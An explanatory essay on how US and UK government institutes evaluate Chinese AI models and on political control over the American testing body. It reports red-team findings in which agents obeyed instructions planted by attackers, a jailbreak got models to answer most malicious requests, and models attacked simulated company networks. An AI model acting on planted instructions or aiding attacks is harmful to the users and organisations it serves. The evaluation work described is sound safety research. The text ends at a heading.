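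The first report compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American models to obey instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get past safeguards), that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

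For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI again used GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss for comparison. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in one mathematics competition, 93.1% to 91.8%.

The next report compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

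The fullest of the 2026 assessments, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, rated the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The newest American models were far stronger at hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

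CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, the week before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded from this that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody had given it access.

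Z.ai itself had warned about GLM-5.3 and held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

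### How the capability score works

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)). CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. A given lead in ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same amount on every task. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten.

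In the May report, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

Each score has a 95% confidence interval, which is 28 points either way for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the model matched GPT-5, the best American score had risen by roughly 460 points in eight months, or about 57 a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would change the estimated lag by only about two weeks.

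The interval does not account for uncertainty about whether CAISI chose the right tests, which matters more. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. It scored much lower on three others: abstract puzzles (46% against 63%), a programming test called PortBench (44% against 60%) and a set of hacking challenges (32% against 46%). CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas, but it used only one test each for DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking and abstract reasoning. The hacking score was also partly an estimate, because CAISI had run only some of the tasks.

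The formula treats ability as a single quantity, which suits a model that is about equally good at everything, but Kimi K3 may not be such a model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted that it did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking. The article suggested that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, which contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model in this way. Anyone who judged Kimi K3's general ability by the joint report's hacking results would therefore probably underrate it.

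### Private test questions

PortBench is one of several tests that CAISI keeps private. Developers train models on internet text that may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks, so a model can score well because it has already seen the answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about equal to the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen and weaker on the private ones, as one would expect if its public scores were inflated. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst.

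But outsiders cannot examine a private test, so if PortBench happened to suit American models for some reason unrelated to programming skill, only CAISI could notice. The abstract puzzles offer some reassurance, because a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote them and the gap on them was about the same size. The best check would be for another government to test the same Chinese models with its own private questions, as UK AISI has done for hacking.

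### Choices that could favour American models

#### Which American models to compare

The measured gap between a Chinese model and American models depends on which American models it is compared with. In the GLM-5.2 report, the best American score on ExploitBench was 57.2%. Six days later, the joint Kimi K3 report compared the Chinese models with the average of the leading American models, which was 76.2% according to The Decoder. GLM-5.2's own score was similar in the two reports (21.4% and 24.4%), but its gap grew from 36 points to 52.

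Comparing Chinese models with the strongest American ones is reasonable if the question is how far China is behind the frontier. CAISI has not always done this. It compared Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5 and Opus 4, which it described as "older models", and using older models would have made the American lead look smaller.

The choice of American models affects cost comparisons even more. CAISI's 2025 claim that DeepSeek was behind on cost relied on a single American model, which was 35% cheaper on average at a similar level of performance. In 2026 CAISI set a rule excluding American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a word or piece of a word), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the cost of running both models on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks,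 ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

UK AISI's cost comparison had a very different result. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which performed about as well on short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28.

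CAISI's rule removes expensive American models before it compares prices, so it can never produce a gap like that. Buyers can still use the comparison to see whether any American model offers similar quality at a similar price. GPT-5.4 mini was a fair match for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with an overall score of 749 against 800 and almost the same results in hacking and programming. But the comparison does not support a general claim that American AI is as cheap as Chinese AI, and the 2026 report did not make one. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was "more cost efficient than other models of similar capability".

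#### Downloaded models and online services

For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and used the American ones through their developers' online services. It warned that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services, which it did not use, might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

This matters because an online service can add protections around a model, such as software that screens requests, which do not come with the downloaded weights. In the tests of safeguards, the American models had these protections and the Chinese models did not. CAISI explained that it tested each model in the form people would use, with the American models as offered to the public and the Chinese models as they would run on a user's own computer. Testing GLM-5.2 without a filter reflects the risk of misuse, since an attacker who downloads the model will not add one.

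CAISI's setup therefore gives a realistic picture of the risk, but it cannot show that Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, because the models differ both in country of origin and in how people access them. Many people also use Chinese models through online services, which may have filters that CAISI did not test. The same problem affects a comparison by Fasano and colleagues, who found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude with its protections on.

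#### American models with protections switched off

When CAISI measured capability, it disabled the safeguards around Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 so that refusals would not hide what they could do. All the models kept any tendency to refuse that came from their training.

Removing the American models' outer protections for testing raises their scores and widens their lead over models that had no such protections to remove. The comparison is a fair measure of ability, but it is misleading about how much help a criminal could get, because the public versions of the American models would often have refused. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten ExploitBench tasks, though it turned down most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose.

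The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports both disclose that CAISI disabled the protections. A reader who sees only the charts could still think the results are for products anyone can buy.

#### Chinese government narratives

CAISI's test for political influence asks a model questions in several languages and checks its answers for Chinese Communist Party talking points. The score is the average percentage of these points that the model agrees with. Kimi K2 Thinking's score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A test in English alone would have made the model look almost uncensored.

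CAISI asked American models the same questions, but an American model could repeat the US government's claims in every answer and still get a perfect score. In 2025 NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many" inaccurate and misleading Chinese narratives as the American models did, but that ratio does not show whether either number was large. The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 omit the test.

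#### Headlines and tables

The headline and the scores differ most in the 2025 DeepSeek report. Scores for the same models, which CAISI later reprinted in its Kimi K2 report, show GPT-5 far ahead of DeepSeek V3.1 at hacking (73.5% to 40% on Cybench). On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the two were almost equal (89.8% to 89%), and DeepSeek V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" was true only in some subjects. The announcement also listed adoption among DeepSeek's weaknesses, though it reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

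The Kimi K2 report has a smaller mismatch. It called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models scored equally on Cybench, but on the other hacking benchmark Kimi scored 50.5% to DeepSeek's 36.7%, the largest gain in the table.

By the summer of 2026 the tone had changed. CAISI (2026) opened its summary of the GLM-5.2 report with the model's strengths, called its record on safeguards and security "mixed", and included no comment from a minister. The summary said GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. It left out the full report's finding that GLM-5.2 did worse than the American models, which if anything favours the Chinese model. The full report does have a competitive side, including a passage on Z.ai's revenue and stock market value that is irrelevant to the model's safety.

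### Results that do not fit a simple bias

CAISI's report plainly states GLM-5.2's strong results in hijacking tests, although Lutnick had described weak security in Chinese models as a reason to avoid foreign AI. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and chose the most effective one for each situation. None of them worked. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models.

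CAISI also took some care to get good performance out of the Chinese models. It used the settings their developers recommended and reproduced some of the developers' own results. For mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai, because GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it.

A testing mishap in Japan shows how much this kind of care can matter. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and the model scored only 0.61 points out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report, the testers checked their records and found that the model had never submitted anything for marking in 32 of 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the model used its earlier reasoning, and its score rose to 8.34, above Opus 4.8's 5.22.

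A tester who expected a Chinese model to do badly might honestly have accepted a score of 0.61. CAISI clearly did not hold GLM-5.3 back, since it scored the model at about 9.8, higher than the 8.70 that Z.ai had reported. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, and Z.ai also combined three runs, according to its model description, *GLM-5.3* (2026).

Framing safety testing as national leadership gives American officials two opposing reasons to misjudge Chinese models. They may want to show that Chinese AI is inferior, which a low score would support, or that it is dangerous, which a high hacking score would support. CAISI's high hacking score for GLM-5.3 is therefore good evidence against an attempt to belittle Chinese models, but weak evidence against an attempt to exaggerate the threat.

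Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, disputed Anthropic's warning about the threat from GLM-5.3, rather than CAISI's report. He pointed out that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. However, attackers rarely announce which software they used, so the absence of publicly linked attacks after a month is weak evidence about what the model can do.

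### The American lead according to other testers

| Tester | Chinese or open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months |
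| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, short tasks | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

CAISI's hacking results are similar to those of other testers. UK AISI used its own tasks and, like CAISI, found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 on the short ones. Japan's institute scored GLM-5.2 at 21.0% on ExploitBench after correcting its settings, almost the same as CAISI's 21.4%. Their scores for Opus 4.8 differed more, at 32.6% in Japan and 38.1% at CAISI, perhaps because CAISI had switched off the model's outer protections.

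These separate results are better evidence than the joint Kimi K3 report, because the two institutes published one set of numbers from one shared exercise and neither checked the other's work independently. The institutes also warned that the report was preliminary and that its overall hacking score for Kimi K3 came from a single benchmark. British involvement did make it harder for American officials to shape the conclusions, and the network attack was a test that UK AISI had used before.

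CAISI's estimates of overall ability are harder to confirm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind, half the lag CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The difference probably comes partly from CAISI's private tests and partly from Epoch AI averaging over several months while CAISI judged one model. CAISI may also have overestimated the lead, but the hacking results give no sign that it generally does so. Epoch AI's estimate of the hacking lag for GLM-5.3, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, was longer than CAISI's for GLM-5.2.

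Measuring the American lead in months can also understate it. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind at hacking, but Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench because the best American models had improved so fast in those months. If CAISI had wanted to exaggerate the lead, it could have put the difference in scores in its headline.

### What CAISI has not published

The publication record gives more reason for concern than the reports themselves. As of early December 2026, every assessment of an individual model since June 2025 on NIST's list of the testing body's publications was of a Chinese model. The list omits the Kimi K2 report, but that model is also Chinese. Before June 2025, the institute's two joint reports with UK AISI covered American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

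CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had published only three reports on particular models. NIST did not break the total down by country, though some of the models were unreleased. The published reports include American models only for comparison with a Chinese release.

This pattern has ordinary explanations. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and gave no matching instruction for American ones. Anyone can test an open-weight model and publish the results, whereas American developers share unreleased models in confidence. Developers have also disclosed some of CAISI's findings themselves, including the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But reports on Chinese models kept appearing after CAISI was reportedly ordered in June 2026 to stop publishing its results, so confidentiality may not fully explain the pattern.

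Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI keep publishing. He tied CAISI's work to the "fight to maintain American leadership in AI" and praised it for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every report is accurate. Suppose an institute tests 20 American and 20 Chinese models and finds a serious flaw in six of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, a company choosing between American and Chinese models would probably conclude that the American ones are safer. The published results would be the same if the institute had found flaws in none of the American models or in 15.

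CAISI's reports are less misleading than this example because they include American scores. Readers can see that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which is a worrying result for an American product. But the reports cover American models only on the questions that CAISI chose for testing a Chinese release, so they would omit a weakness that it found only in an American model.

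CAISI could test American and Chinese models both as downloads and through online services to find out whether the difference in safeguards comes from the country or from the way people get the models. If the Chinese models did worse only when downloaded, the American advantage would lie mainly in the services' filters. If they did worse in both forms, there would be stronger evidence that American developers are more careful. A second institute would have to repeat the tests to separate real differences from the tester's own bias.

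The Kimi K2 report includes a partial comparison of open-weight models, since it tests Kimi K2 Thinking against gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of eight capability benchmarks and lost only on Cybench. The match was uneven, because Kimi K2 Thinking was newer and much larger. But a report that compared only open models would have shown China in the lead.

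## Who controls the testers and who sees their results

Officials can affect what the public learns from a test without running it or falsifying any numbers. They can choose who runs the testing body, give that person orders and decide which results to publish. Suppose testers find that a domestic model breaks into a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. A director who hopes for good news could end the test there, instead of paying for a hundred attempts with better tools. A superior could move the team to a rival country's model the next morning. Whoever approves publication could delay the report until months after the model's release.

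If a director loses the job because of where they used to work, the remaining staff learn which connections are risky. An acting director may also find it hard to refuse a superior who is about to choose the permanent director.

A superior can change an office's priorities without mentioning any particular result. In 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency replaced a formerly independent research office with a new unit inside the agency head's office. Graham (2026), in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, reports that an official later said the administration's priorities were swaying the agency's research. That is one official's view, but people who read only an agency's finished studies can't see what it decided not to study.

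### The American testing body in 2026

Much of what outsiders know about who controls the American testing body in 2026 comes from anonymous sources. The table separates their accounts from what officials have confirmed.

| Month | Event | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns loses the director's job | The Commerce Department named Chris Fall as director | The White House objected to Burns's past work at Anthropic |
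| June | CAISI has to stop publishing model assessments | No published instruction | White House officials gave the instruction |
| July | Fall resigns | The department confirmed it and named an acting director | The appointment was always temporary |
| October | Three senior officials are to move to the White House | Nothing | A White House official described the plan |
| November | Officials report informally to a White House office | Nothing | Two former officials described the request |

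#### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department chose Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, and replaced him within days. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, having refused it unrestricted use of its technology.

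Burns would have been in charge of testing models from Anthropic, a recent employer, which was a legitimate reason to hesitate over him. But he could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, and the department had already chosen him. If the Post's account is right, the White House removed him because of his connection with a company it was quarrelling with. That would be political control, and it could make tests of one American company harsher, whereas critics of leadership framing usually fear leniency.

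The department said his replacement, Fall, would help "ensure America leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models". Leadership here meant being the best at testing, which is compatible with finding faults in American products. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, although the April announcement had called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office on 30 June, became acting head of CAISI. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

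#### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed his executive order on AI security, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's unnamed sources identified one of the officials as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but called the president's AI programme "a whole-of-government effort".

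Two members of Congress then wrote to the administration. On 26 June, Senator Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's new role but argued that published findings helped companies and independent researchers build better models and tests.

In an August letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave Lutnick until 1 September to explain the blocked reports, the changes of director and the removal of the testing agreements from the department's website. Neither letter independently confirms the instruction, since both rely on press reports. Khanna also wrote that the White House had "ousted" both directors, but the accounts of Fall's departure describe a resignation.

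#### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, said three senior officials from the testing center would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official had told The Information that about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job, Lutnick invited both men to help manage the center.

In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in a story that ABC News republished as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center, but in a general statement it promised "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology.

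In both the October and November reports, the White House was gaining influence, but the reports differ on whether staff would move there or only report there. A serving White House official described the October plan, and former officials described the November one. No published order confirms either version, and the center was still issuing documents through NIST in late November.

The center already had little formal independence, although the Associated Press called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". Lutnick had set its priorities in 2025, and Transformer quotes the department's mission as creating "the conditions for economic growth". Reporting to the White House would give the center new supervisors who, like the old one, want American AI to succeed. It would also bring the testers closer to the people who decide whether to restrict a model.

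### What the center stopped publishing

The Associated Press wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. NIST lists five publications after the reported instruction:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, released on 17 July
- the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, released on 23 July
- an assessment of GLM-5.3, released on 17 September
- guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, released in October
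- draft guidance on measuring uplift, released on 24 November

Only the last of these appeared after the Associated Press story. The center could still publish general advice alongside an intelligence agency. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NSA's AI security center helped with the October guidance.

NIST's list contains no assessment of an individual American model from this period or the previous year. The instruction may therefore have prevented a series of public reports on American models from starting, but it did not end one. The best explanation for the record is that the instruction covered models that American companies share in confidence, while reports on Chinese models and general guidance could continue.

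Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the start, or they may have approved each report separately. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared a week after the model's release, so any approval must have been quick. Case-by-case approval would give officials more influence over the public record than a complete halt, because they could read each result before deciding whether to release it.

Khanna complained about a different omission, that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish such results "as appropriate", which left officials free not to. CAISI had already left this test out of its 1 May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the June instruction cannot have caused the original omission.

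The Kimi K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI also mentions, without naming them, four publicly released closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) that had completed the same simulated attack on a company network. The two most capable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Knowing which models they were could help a company decide what to buy or defend against. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, published six days earlier, had named the American models in its comparisons.

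### Executive Order 14409

The executive order that the White House issued on 2 June opens with leadership framing. It attributes the American lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and describes a cybersecurity effort that would strengthen "our global AI dominance". Section 3 then sets out a process for testing models:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark to measure how capable AI models are in cyber operations.
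2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

Developers can decline to take part. The 30 days come before trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive the model, so the public may get it even later.

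The NSA director makes the "determination" about covered models after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and others. They can advise the director, but the order gives them no vote. The order doesn't make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model crosses it. In a letter, Budd interpreted the order as letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the order gives that task to the agencies running the process.

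The "covered" label depends only on a model's cyber capabilities, not on whether the model is safe, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify if it were poor at hacking. The order does not specify what should happen if testers find a serious danger. *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections. The developer might still hesitate, because the administration had shown it was willing to restrict a company's models by other means.

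The order never mentions CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Secretary only a consulting role, through NIST's director. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The order also doesn't tell CAISI to stop publishing. If White House officials told it to, that was their own choice about how to carry out the order.

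An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. According to the Brennan Center, Trump rejected that draft because it might stifle innovation. The earlier examples used an invented 2% chance of finding a particular weakness on each working day. At that rate, testers would have about a 73% chance of finding it in 90 calendar days but only 35% in 30. Testers may have other access to a model, so the real loss could be smaller. Even so, concern about slowing the industry appears to have directly reduced the time available for a test.

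The NSA has a conflict of interest that the Commerce Department did not have. It defends American networks and also spies on foreign ones, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it. Mitchell cited an Axios report that the agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The NSA might therefore want to label many models as covered in order to see them early, or avoid discouraging a developer whose products it uses. Its expertise may still make the tests better than CAISI could manage alone.

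### The August framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that a White House official said they had met the deadline and were discussing next steps. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework.

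The public knew that a voluntary framework existed and that it covered tests of hacking ability. The order also disclosed the framework's general outline. But officials had not released the final terms, so outsiders could not check how the threshold worked or what testers were allowed to say about a model afterwards.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the framework could leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow or if the review was too short. Congress would need the framework's text to judge these risks. A classified version could answer lawmakers' questions, but it would not inform the public or help foreign governments or companies decide how much to trust the tests.

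### Reasons for keeping results secret

The Journal's sources linked the June instruction to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed test report could show attackers which model to use and how to get past its safeguards. Publishing a benchmark's questions would also make later scores on it less reliable. Companies may refuse to share unreleased models if their trade secrets could leak, and the order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property.

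Secrecy predates the leadership framing of 2025 and 2026. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also did not provide for public transparency, although the institutes published two joint reports in 2024.

These are good reasons to keep attack methods, test questions and details of unreleased models secret, but weaker reasons to withhold a summary of results once an American company has released a model. CAISI published its finding that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking, even though anyone could download it and nobody could recall it. If that warning did more good than harm, a similar warning about a released American model might too. Supporters of secrecy could reply that American companies cooperate only in confidence, but that is an argument for preserving testers' access to models, which is separate from protecting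 the public from attackers.

When a tester says nothing publicly, developers decide which of its findings the public hears. In *SCOOP* (2026), Mitchell quotes Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The statement may accurately describe what the researchers thought, but it reached the public as a company's summary, without figures, while the company was trying to end government restrictions on its models.

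Selective announcements can mislead the public even if every statement is true. Suppose a government tests 100 models and finds a serious flaw in 30. If developers announce 80% of the favourable results and 20% of the unfavourable ones, the public hears about 56 good results and 6 bad ones. The share with a serious flaw would appear to be about 10%, when it is really 30%.

Of the 38 models that nobody mentioned, 24 (63%) would have a flaw. A careful reader could treat silence as a warning, but only if they knew the government had tested the model. Publishing a list of completed tests would provide that information without revealing how any attack worked. CAISI reported a total of more than 40 evaluations in May but didn't publish a full list of models, so the total doesn't show which ones were tested.

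### Whether moving closer to power helps

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The Associated Press also reported a hope that closer ties to Trump would bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both arguments address a real weakness, since CAISI, according to Transformer, had only a peripheral part in the administration's decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models that summer. Fall had been briefed on the capabilities of Anthropic's models, and the center seems to have tested them, but the results had little apparent influence.

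The center was also short of money. The Associated Press put its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of what UK AISI receives. Transformer estimated about $15 million for the year because it included half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. On either figure, an ally in the White House could be valuable, since independence alone does not enable a tester without money or influence to protect the public.

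Testers risk taking sides in the dispute they are supposed to inform. Transformer described the decisions on Anthropic's models as a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A tester who works for one side may feel pressure to supply evidence for it. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Officials this close to the testing could also exaggerate a danger in the models of a company they dislike.

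There is little sign yet that White House involvement has brought the benefits its supporters hope for. If The Information's account is right, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center in about April. That would have been before the order, which gave the center no role by name, and before the reported halt in publication. The two men may have declined or started much later, so this is weak evidence against the view that White House involvement helps. But both are now expected to strengthen the center, and the Journal's sources linked one of them to silencing it.

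### Britain's institute inside a ministry

UK AISI's parent ministry, DSIT, also has mixed aims, since it promotes AI and signs agreements with developers on economic cooperation. The institute is close to political leaders and intelligence agencies. Transformer reported that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

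It nevertheless publishes much more than CAISI about the behaviour of American models. It disclosed the August 2026 incident and named the American models involved a week after staff stopped the tests. It has also published comparisons of named models and long-term trends in their capabilities. However, it has not published its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The British example makes it unlikely that reporting to a promotional ministry or having close contact with a head of government is enough to silence a tester. But British ministers have less reason to protect the reputation of American products, even if they want the companies' investment, so the example does not show how much the reporting line matters by itself. UK AISI has a record of openness, but as part of a ministry it can publish only as long as ministers allow it. A government with a leading national company to protect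 might be less willing to allow this.

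## When concern for national leadership makes testing stricter

A government with a leading AI company to protect may also want strict tests, because foreign customers have little reason to trust a tester that passes almost everything. On this view, a tester known for being strict is a national asset, because its approval helps domestic companies sell abroad and its expertise gives the country influence over how others test.

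Suppose 80 of 100 models are safe and 20 are dangerous. A strict tester passes 72 of the safe models and 2 of the dangerous ones, so a buyer can be 97% confident that a model that passed is safe. A lenient tester passes 79 safe models and 16 dangerous ones, so a buyer can be only 83% confident, compared with 80% without any test. A bank that wants 95% confidence would buy only models the strict tester had passed. The strict tester wrongly rejects eight safe models instead of one, but it lets the makers of the other 72 sell to the bank.

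The argument fails if buyers can't tell how strict a tester is. A lenient tester's approval would then sell just as well and delay fewer products.

### Reputation at the US Food and Drug Administration

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter explained how a good reputation can make an agency strict. The FDA decides whether companies may sell new medicines. By reputation, Carpenter meant what doctors, patients, companies, legislators and others believe about an agency's abilities and duties. A good reputation makes it easier for an agency to win legal powers and deference from courts, so its officials have a reason to protect that reputation.

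In Carpenter's account, officials cannot fully take back an approval. If a medicine hurts people, they can withdraw it, but the public will remember who approved it. If they wait, they can still approve it later with more evidence. They therefore keep asking for data until the drawbacks of further delay, including criticism from waiting patients, outweigh the value of learning more.

The best-known evidence is the case of thalidomide, a sedative that an American company applied to sell in 1960. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly held up the application because she found the safety data inadequate. Doctors then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for resisting the company, and Congress gave the agency more power by requiring companies to prove that new medicines work. Carpenter argued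 that FDA staff had been raising their standards in the 1950s, so thalidomide strengthened an agency that was already demanding.

Carpenter's statistical work shows that concern for reputation can also speed up a decision. In a 2002 article, he found that the FDA approved medicines sooner when the disease had wealthier patient groups and more press coverage. The theory predicts this, since delay embarrasses an agency more when people notice it. But officials may have been responding to patients' needs, which press coverage can also reflect.

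A strict agency can still be wrong, and critics have long argued that the FDA is too cautious because people harmed by a bad medicine are easier to identify than people who died waiting for a good one. The FDA can also keep a product out of the American market, whereas a safety institute that only tests and advises has to build its reputation on its findings.

### Britain's evaluation of Claude Mythos

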